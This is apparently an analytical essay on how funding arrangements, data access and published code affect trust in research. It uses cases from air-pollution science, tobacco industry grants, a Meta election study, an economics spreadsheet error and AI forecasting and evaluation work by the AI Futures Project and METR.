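The institute's best-known project began with a dispute over two studies by outside researchers. Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Two years later, Arden Pope and colleagues, using American Cancer Society records on 552,138 adults, found a 17% higher death rate in the most polluted of 50 cities than in the least polluted. Both studies linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across.

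In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set its first limits on fine particles. Critics argued that the researchers might not have allowed enough for smoking and lack of exercise, and that a few years of pollution readings could not represent long-term exposure. Industry representatives and members of Congress demanded the data. The researchers could not simply publish the records because they had promised the participants confidentiality.

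Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis of their two studies and offered it full access. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) reports that its board first appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the work. The board excluded anyone who had taken part in the studies, but did not automatically exclude people who had spoken for or against the EPA's limits. One panel member, Suresh Moolgavkar, had criticised this line of research in print. Another published critic, Frederick Lipfert, joined a separate advisory board, alongside people from Mobil, the EPA and the car workers' union.

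Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel checked them for close ties to the original researchers, authorship of the EPA's scientific review, and work for either side of the policy dispute. It recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the board approved the choice. Under a contract, Harvard and the American Cancer Society kept ownership of the original data. Krewski's team could use the data on a secure computer system and had to return or destroy its copies afterwards. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments, but took no part in the analysis. Neither the EPA nor the companies reviewed the report before it was published.

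The team first checked whether the published numbers were right. Auditors compared samples of the data with the original records and found a few errors, which made no material difference. Using the same data and methods, the team estimated that the death rate was 28% higher in the most polluted of the six cities (originally 26%) and 18% higher in the American Cancer Society study (originally 17%).

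This showed that the results were reproducible, but the critics had mainly attacked the methods, so the team then varied those. Adjusting for the participants' physical activity, lung function and marital status changed little. Other changes weakened the association without removing it. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar air and death rates, so they are not fully independent evidence, and the estimated effect of fine particles shrank when the team allowed for this. It also shrank when the team adjusted for sulphur dioxide, which was itself associated with deaths. The team concluded that more than one component of polluted air might be responsible. It also found a stronger association among people who had not finished high school, which nobody had reported before.

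The EPA could therefore point out that the main finding had held up in almost every test the data allowed, and industry that fine particles might not cause all the harm. The institute's reviewers added that the adjustment for neighbouring cities might have been too strong, and that no single study of this kind can establish cause.

The reanalysis settled most of the argument about whether the original researchers' calculations were correct. Carmakers continued to fund the institute. In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit on fine particles and tightened its daily one. The institute later published a longer follow-up of the American Cancer Society participants. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reported that the follow-up suggested the effect of particle pollution on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than previously thought.

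Some opponents never accepted the arrangement. In August 2013, 13 years after Krewski's team had examined the data behind the two studies, the Republican majority on the House science committee voted to subpoena the EPA for them. When data are confidential, outsiders have to trust whoever chose the people who examined them. The institute had chosen those people about as carefully as anyone could, but it had not made the data public, so critics still could not run their own analyses.

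### Two sponsors on the same side

The two sponsors no longer contribute equal amounts. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA grants for its air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million the next year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. EPA funding for a separate energy programme rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, so the agency still provided more than half of the institute's total income.

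The new five-year grant will probably not restore the balance between EPA and industry funding. According to HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, the EPA awarded the institute $15 million for September 2025 to August 2030. The previous grant, described in EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*, was $25 million. EPA funding therefore falls from $5 million a year to $3 million, well below what industry now pays.

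The sponsors' interests may have changed more than their contributions. HigherGov lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the EPA goals the new grant is supposed to serve. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that in January 2026 the agency ended its long-standing practice of putting a money value on better health when it sets pollution limits. A month later the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the basis for emission limits on cars. Roll Call's *EPA’s end to endangerment finding eases rules for carmakers* (2026) quotes the head of the carmakers' main trade association calling the previous government's limits "unachievable".

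Greenhouse gases are a separate matter from the particles that Krewski's team studied, but joint funding by industry and government protects a research body only while the two sponsors want different answers. If both would welcome a finding that exhaust does little harm, neither has much reason to object to a study that leans that way. A leaflet from the Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) states that joint funding "ensures" independence, which is too strong. When the sponsors agree, the protection has to come from the two committees and the institute's rule of publishing everything.

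So far those seem to be holding. In 2025 the institute published a study finding that national limits on exhaust had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against traffic jams had achieved little. Carmakers seeking looser limits are unlikely to have wanted the first result. But the institute chose that study years ago, under the old balance. Any effect of the new balance would appear first in the topics the institute picks from now on.

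### The Council for Tobacco Research

Cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, shortly after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. It, too, had a board of outside scientists. Harmon McAllister, a former scientific director of the council, described how it chose grants when he testified for the cigarette companies in a federal court case (*Joint Defendants’ Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*). He said that members of the Scientific Advisory Board, some of them from the government's National Cancer Institute, rated each application, and the scientific director used their ratings to decide which to fund. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes the organisation's promise that its grantees would enjoy "complete scientific freedom".

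At least some of the board's members believed in this arrangement. One of them, the cell biologist Gordon Sato, liked to tell a joke about a nineteenth-century doctor who takes money from a condom maker and assures his dean that a machine in his basement turns dirty money into clean. *When Researchers Accept Funding From the Tobacco Industry*, written while the council was still active, explains Sato's point that how scientists use the money matters, not where it comes from. This view is reasonable if scientists control all of the money.

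The Los Angeles Times article *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) used internal documents to show that cigarette companies' top lawyers had made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and organisations in the 1970s and 1980s. These grants bypassed the Scientific Advisory Board. The lawyers wanted research that could help the companies defend themselves in court.

That same week, the council's head, James Glenn, testified before Congress that independent scientists did the research, that the public could see the results and that "industry exercises no control", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Under questioning, he admitted that the council had bypassed its board to make grants that industry lawyers requested. A year later, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of documents from the cigarette maker Brown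 & Williamson and other sources, found that scientific merit had played little part in the lawyers' choices.

The scientific board could not prevent this, because it had authority only over the applications that reached it. The board may even have made the special projects more useful, because its grants went to respectable laboratories whose reputation lent credibility to everything else the council funded. The University of Minnesota had done millions of dollars' worth of research for the council since 1956. In the Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research*, critics of the industry described two separate channels for grants, one run by independent scientists, which the university had dealt with, and another run by lawyers.

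The choice of topics weakened the separation even in the board's own programme. A grant to study how cells divide may produce excellent biology without showing whether cigarettes cause cancer. The companies could truthfully announce that they were spending millions on independent research while telling smokers that scientists did not yet know the answer. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, the judge in the case where McAllister had testified, ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public, partly through the council. She found that much of the research its board had funded had little to do with whether smoking was dangerous.

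This could work without anyone falsifying or suppressing a result. A reader who examined any one grant would have found nothing wrong with it.

The industry's opponents rejected the council entirely. Minnesota made it a defendant when the state sued the cigarette companies, and the council dissolved in 1998. More than a million pages of its records eventually became public, but only through the courts and a leak. By then researchers had found that authors with tobacco ties were far more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

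### The Facebook and Instagram election study

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta (then called Facebook) agreed to work with outside academics on a large study of how its platforms affect political attitudes. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. They chose 15 more researchers themselves, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023).

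Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They preregistered their analyses. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, states that the academics had the final say on the analysis plan, the text and whether to publish. Every paper had an academic as its lead author. Senior managers at Meta were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. These terms gave the academics more formal control over publication than academics had in most of the drug trials described earlier.

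The two sides also asked Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to watch the project and report on it. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read emails, drafts and reviews. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) includes an interview with him about what he had seen.

Wagner's main concern was the data. The academics could have seen the raw data by becoming temporary employees of Meta, but they refused in order to stay independent, so Meta's staff ran the analyses. The academics could check the code and watch over a shared screen, but they could not explore the data on their own computers. Staying financially independent of Meta therefore made them rely more on its staff for access to the data. Many AI evaluators face the same kind of dependence.

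People who cannot see the data do not know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but would probably not volunteer anything more. One group of academics asked for data on who follows whom and understood that they could not have it. After a journal had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said that they could have had such data, and that another team on the project was using a version of it. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

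Meta also limited what the academics could study. It could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or broke the law or its legal agreements. It let them study the effect of switching off parts of the existing platforms, but not invent new features that might reduce polarisation. The study could therefore show whether Facebook's design was worse than a few simple alternatives, but not whether Meta could have built a better one.

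The order of the papers was another difficulty. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first and told Wagner that they expected small effects from them. This order had good reasons behind it, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them, and the academics agreed to it. But as a result, the first headlines, in July 2023, were mostly about how little difference Facebook had made. Later papers have not simply reversed that impression. The title of a 2026 paper on untrustworthy sources, listed by the University of Texas at Austin (2026), reports "no attitudinal effects".

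Wagner published his assessment, "Independence by Permission", in *Science* alongside the first papers. He considered the research rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but did not think it should be a model for others. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* quotes his conclusion that "independence by permission is not independent at all". This goes a little further than his evidence. The academics had a good deal of independence, since they overruled Meta's researchers on methods and wrote what they wanted, but they had no way to continue if Meta withdrew.

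They also had no control over how Meta used their work. In Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to research showing little evidence that its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Critics pointed out in Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* that hardly anyone had claimed they did so alone. Stroud and Tucker had persuaded Meta not to release the statement before the papers, and *Science* objected to its interpretation, but neither could stop Meta from publishing it.

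### Changes to the feed during the experiment

The sharpest dispute over the study began a year later. In one of its experiments, which ran from late September to late December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues compared Facebook users who kept the normal feed, sorted by an algorithm, with a randomly chosen group who saw the newest posts first. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed, and the researchers concluded that such algorithms might not be the root cause of growing polarisation.

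Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the normal feed was unusual in those months because Meta made 63 emergency changes to it around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these "break-glass" measures. Using a different set of data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

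By a rough calculation, if the emergency measures caused the whole drop and lasted throughout the experiment, Facebook's usual algorithm would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. Bagchi and colleagues warn that the two datasets measure untrustworthy content differently and cover periods that do not match exactly, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

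Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their comparison is still sound for what it measured, because users were randomly assigned to feeds. It shows what Facebook's algorithm did during an emergency, when Meta was trying hard to limit misinformation. The disagreement is about whether it also shows what the algorithm does at other times. Two of the academics, Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, have since defended the project against its critics. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that academics who rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers produce results that others cannot easily replicate.

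Preregistration did not help here, because it bound only the academics and not Meta. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company that knew researchers were studying it could change its algorithm to look better. They do not show that Meta did so, and the election and the fear of unrest explain the measures well enough, but the academics could not have ruled out such a motive from their data. The dates and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

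### What differed between the cases

All three bodies had distinguished outside scientists and a written promise of independence, so neither feature helps much in telling a good arrangement from a bad one.

| | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research | Facebook and Instagram study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | EPA and vehicle makers, until recently about half each | Cigarette companies | Meta, though the academics took no pay |
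| Who chose the projects | A committee of scientists, within a plan that sponsors help to shape | A board of scientists for ordinary grants, company lawyers for special projects | The academics, among designs that Meta would allow |
| Who held the data | In the reanalysis, Harvard and the American Cancer Society, which gave the new team full access | Mostly the scientists who did the work | Meta |
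| Who could block publication | Neither sponsor | Officially nobody | Meta, on privacy or legal grounds |
| Whether opponents accepted the results | Mostly, though some in Congress kept asking for the data | No | In part, with a continuing dispute about the feed |

The tobacco council failed mainly because its funders could also pay for projects that scientists had not chosen. A rule that scientists choose the projects protects a body only if it covers every project, and outsiders can check this only if they can see a complete list of what the funders paid for. The Health Effects Institute comes closer to providing such a list, because it publishes a report on each study it funds. In the election study, the academics chose the analyses and wrote the papers, but Meta controlled both the feed they were studying and the data about it. Better contract terms could have given the academics the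 raw data, but they would also have needed Meta to promise to record changes to the feed.

The institute also had sponsors who distrusted each other, and this may explain more of its success than its committees do. The carmakers and the EPA would each have complained loudly if the other had tampered with the reanalysis, whereas no cigarette company had any reason to complain about the special projects. But the three cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to separate the effect of two-sided funding from that of the committees, the subject or the character of the people involved.

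Acceptance by opponents is also an imperfect test. Krewski's team confirmed the original findings, which suited the regulator that had already acted on them. If the team had overturned those findings, environmental groups might have attacked the institute for taking carmakers' money, and its reputation might be worse today.

These cases are also unusually well documented. The institute has described its procedures at length, lawsuits opened the tobacco council's files, and Meta let an observer into its meetings. Most research with industry ties leaves no such record. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had industry ties that its authors could have disclosed, such as earlier funding, joint work or employment. Most of these papers did not mention the ties, so readers had no reason to ask who had chosen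 the question or held the data.

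## Published models and methods tested by outsiders

Few research bodies let observers into their meetings, but any of them can publish the data and calculations behind a result so that critics can redo the work. How much this helps depends on how complete the published material is and whether anyone checks it.

### A debt study recalculated from its spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the study to argue for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the figure from public data. He found the reason only after Reinhart sent him the working spreadsheet.

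Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin reported in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013) that these economies had in fact grown by an average of 2.2% a year. A formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet stopped five rows short, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. They had also omitted some early post-war years for three countries, and had given every country equal weight regardless of how many years it had been heavily in debt.

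The formula became famous, but it moved the average by only about 0.3 percentage points. New Zealand's missing data mattered more. The country had five years of heavy debt, with average growth of 2.6%, but the calculation included only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because only seven countries remained in the high-debt group, that year made up a seventh of the result. Including the other four years would have raised the average by about 1.5 points.

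Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the error in the formula and defended their weighting. They also pointed out that growth was still lower in heavily indebted countries, at 2.2% in the corrected figures where debt was above 90% of GDP and 3.2% where it was just below. The recalculation removed the sudden collapse in growth but left a milder association, and neither version can show whether debt slows growth or slow growth adds to debt.

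### The forecast behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group in Berkeley whose members think AI could soon far surpass people. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI does so in 2027, possibly ending in human extinction. The group has a stake in whether readers find its dates plausible, but it released the code behind them and offered to pay people who found mistakes.

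The code forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend METR measured. In early 2025, the best AI models could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. The method assumes that this length doubles every 4.5 months at first, and calculates when it will reach a level the forecaster chooses. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The code then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to produce a range of dates.

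The results depend heavily on the shape of the trend. In 45% of the runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Getting from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes about ten doublings, or 45 months at a steady pace and 29 months with this acceleration. Getting to ten years of work (at 2,000 hours a year) takes about 16 doublings, and the acceleration cuts the time from 73 months to 37.

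The forecasters preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, then adds time for everything the test leaves out.

### What an outside physicist found in the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, after working through the model's roughly 300 lines of code in their spare time. titotal's main objection was to the accelerating curve, in which each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months, so in the model AI can do tasks of any length after 45 months, wherever it starts. Another reader had changed the starting point from 15 minutes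 to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

METR's 11 data points were too few to justify the curve either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and both fitted closely. Task length reached infinity by 2030 on one curve and a few months on the other.

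titotal also ran the model backwards, which its authors had not done before publishing it. It implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself had put the benefit from AI tools at between 3% and 30%. For the other method, the write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code never used that curve. Each forecaster had simply typed in a range of dates. (titotal at first called this a falsehood, then apologised for the word after finding the dates in a table in the write-up.)

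A graph that the group's members had shared as *AI 2027*'s prediction did not come from the model. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough idea. People who checked new AI systems against the graph were therefore not testing the forecast.

In December, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* confirmed that the odd result for 2022 came largely from a bug, and that fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months. With further corrections, many from another critic, Peter Johnson, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

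The group kept the accelerating curve and now thought it should have given it more than 45% weight. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. The group also replied that anyone who lowers the starting point to 15 nanoseconds should make the first doubling take longer, because the speed of doubling presumably depends on how capable AI already is.

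That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example. But the argument from infinity shows only that the curve must steepen at some point if such an AI arrives. It gives little basis for estimating when or how fast. Lifland estimated the rate partly from his own sense of how much harder a four-month coding project is than a one-month one.

titotal's broader complaint was that nobody should plan their life around a model with so little theory or data behind it. The group answered that people have to plan anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is implicitly guessing when AI will change the job market, and an explicit model is better than intuition alone. Publishing the code could not settle that argument, though it did settle the one about the bug.

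Finding the flaws in open code also takes a determined reader. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its writer had earlier altered the same code, cutting the chance of the accelerating curve to roughly zero because it looked suspicious, but had missed many of the problems titotal found.

### Later versions of the forecast

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. In the group's own breakdown of a five-year shift, about two years came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had inadvertently assumed that new ideas never get harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another,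 and revised estimates of other quantities added the last. Most of the change therefore came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI.

Anyone can change the new model's settings on a website, but its 33 adjustable quantities make it harder to understand. A METR researcher built an alternative with eight, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and noted that changing one number in the larger model could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That number sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets, the subject of titotal's main objection to the first version. By then the group had given the number a range of uncertainty, but nobody had found data that could be used to estimate it precisely.

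METR, though a critic, is close to the AI Futures Project. Its office is one floor below the project's, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and its measurements are a main input to the forecast. METR's revision of them in early 2026 was one reason for the earlier date in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028.

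Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that relying on METR's measure had "huge weaknesses" and added two other starting points, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for each, and they acknowledged that they might unconsciously have picked numbers that confirmed their views. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group brought its forecasts forward again in November.

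The outside corrections moved the forecast date later, and new evidence has since moved it earlier. By the group's own grading, AI has advanced at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027, close to the date the faulty code had produced. The critics showed that the reasoning behind the date was unsound, but the date could still turn out to be about right.

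### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure. METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fitted a logistic curve to each AI model's results, showing how the chance of success falls from near certainty on short tasks to near zero on long ones. The time horizon is the human working time at which the curve passes 50%. If an AI model succeeded on 90% of ten-minute tasks and 10% of thousand-minute tasks, its horizon would be 100 minutes, since the curve uses the logarithm of time. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be about 23 minutes. METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

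METR has released its analysis code, the results of individual runs and some of the tasks. It keeps many of the other tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. Outsiders can therefore redraw METR's curves but cannot repeat all the tests.

Several outsiders have used METR's material to reach their own conclusions. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo pointed out that METR's curve-fitting can sometimes lower an AI model's horizon when the model gets better at certain tasks.

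Other critics doubt that the number means much. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, largely from its own network. He took much of his argument about the tasks from METR's own paper, which lists ways they differ from real work. For example, a computer can score all of them, and none involves working with other people. These objections are strong reasons not to treat a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend, unless the tasks have become less realistic over time.

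Naam compared METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. This is the most direct test so far of whether the measure applies to ordinary work, but the figures come from the companies themselves and outsiders cannot reproduce them.

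The measure has also begun to run out of difficult tasks. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not tell where it would start to fail. METR staff urged people not to rely on the figure.

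*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest version. It adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks address part of Witkin's complaint, but they are harder for outsiders to check, because critics can rerun a program that scores code but must rely on the staff's judgment of whether an idea is useful.

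### A result that METR did not expect

In early 2025 METR also ran a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

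METR was founded out of concern about rapid AI progress, but it published this finding, which suggested that AI was less useful than even its users thought. A body that hid inconvenient results would have had good reason to hide this one, though publishing it does not prove that METR publishes everything.

A follow-up with newer tools found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR believes these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it. The AI Futures Project's forecast uses the same quantity. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. His best guess is 2, partly because Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 4 in a survey. The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust such surveys. The AI Futures Project accepts that the employees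 probably exaggerate, but argues that this would not distort the growth rate much unless the exaggeration was also growing.

### What a reader needs to rerun an AI evaluation

The score of an AI evaluation depends on many choices besides the test questions. To repeat one, an outsider needs at least the following.

| Item | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | One name, such as GPT-4, can cover several versions with different abilities |
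| Tools and surrounding software | A model that can run code or search the web can solve tasks that it would otherwise fail |
| Prompts | Clearer instructions or worked examples can raise the score |
| Number of attempts | A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five tries 83% of the time |
| Grading | An AI grader may accept answers that an expert would reject |
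| Exclusions | A score of 60 out of 100 becomes 67% if the evaluator drops ten failed tasks as faulty |
| Uncertainty | With 100 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way |

A study with a complete record may still be impossible to rerun. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 AI models METR had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

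In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned requirements like these into a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it state, among other things, the exact version tested, which safeguards were switched on, how they drew out the model's best performance, how many runs they did and how well human experts scored. They also state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they recorded this in advance. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which rewrote a published biology test to replace multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This probably improved the test, but outsiders cannot compare the scores without knowing exactly what changed. STREAM is used to grade only the report, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

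Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 AI models and 635 benchmarks, for a short list of settings needed to rerun the tests. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. About 94% lacked the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, and 96% lacked the limit on answer length. For tests in which AI agents carry out long tasks, the plan and limits of the run were always missing.

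Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators did, but both left out most of what a reader would need. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups had reported on, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

The study probably overstates the gap somewhat. Reuel and colleagues gathered many results automatically from leaderboards and databases, which may omit settings that the original report gives in an appendix. They also count a result as incomplete even if only the length limit is missing. But a reader who consults the same leaderboards lacks the same details.

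Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers can rarely compare two sources. Scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where they could compare results from different organisations. Some of that difference is ordinary chance variation, which the threshold doesn't account for, but nobody can tell how much without the settings.

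### Openness and test security

Evaluators have two good reasons not to publish everything. AI developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so a published test may end up in the training data. A model that can solve half of a 100-question test, but has memorised 20 of the answers, will score about 60%. Publishing can also be dangerous, because readers may learn something about making biological weapons from a detailed test of knowledge about them.

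Both reasons apply mainly to the questions and answers. Hardly any of the settings that Reuel and colleagues found missing would help a model cheat or a terrorist build a weapon. A developer can reveal the temperature, the number of attempts and the margin of error while keeping every question secret.

Evaluators can delay publishing the test questions themselves. They can release a few examples immediately and the rest once AI models are too capable for the test to be useful, or keep a holdout set that developers never see. Delay works well against contamination, because an old test needs little protection, but it does not work for dangerous knowledge, which may be just as harmful in five years.

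McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The public then has to trust whoever chose the reviewer, as with Krewski's reanalysis of confidential health records. A brief statement that the reviewer has seen the material is also much weaker than a reanalysis, since titotal found the bug in the AI Futures Project's code by running it in a way its authors had not thought of.

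METR's recent work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of partial disclosure. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this finding, though it was at least awkward for the company, which had stated in August that its models did not yet speed up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. A second reviewer could test that judgement, but only if Anthropic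 granted the same access.

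## How AI evaluators are funded and what their agreements allow

Anthropic was able to redact most of METR's reasoning because evaluators see a company's internal data only on terms the company accepts. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, developers tend to share non-public information under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several evaluators and OpenAI have nevertheless described their terms. These documents are good evidence of what the parties agreed to, but weaker evidence of how they behave when a finding is embarrassing.

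### METR's income

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant, described in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), was about $17 million, part of a $38 million award for a joint project with the research institute RAND. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) puts METR's total contributions for 2024 at $13.6 million. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than five times the 2024 total. METR's *Updates* lists uses for the money, including risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and work on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

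METR's listed donors include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Britain's AI Security Institute is also on the list, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. The list gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether METR could afford to lose its largest donor.

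METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" people who work at the leading ones, a rule it repeats in *Why donate?*. In an older fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. The change matters because such employees often own shares that could lose value after a damaging report. The published rule does not mention former employees, who may still own shares, or outside investors in AI companies.

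The companies do give METR free access to their models in the form of tokens, the units in which they meter use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they cover costs that donors would otherwise have to pay. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that the free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with the companies.

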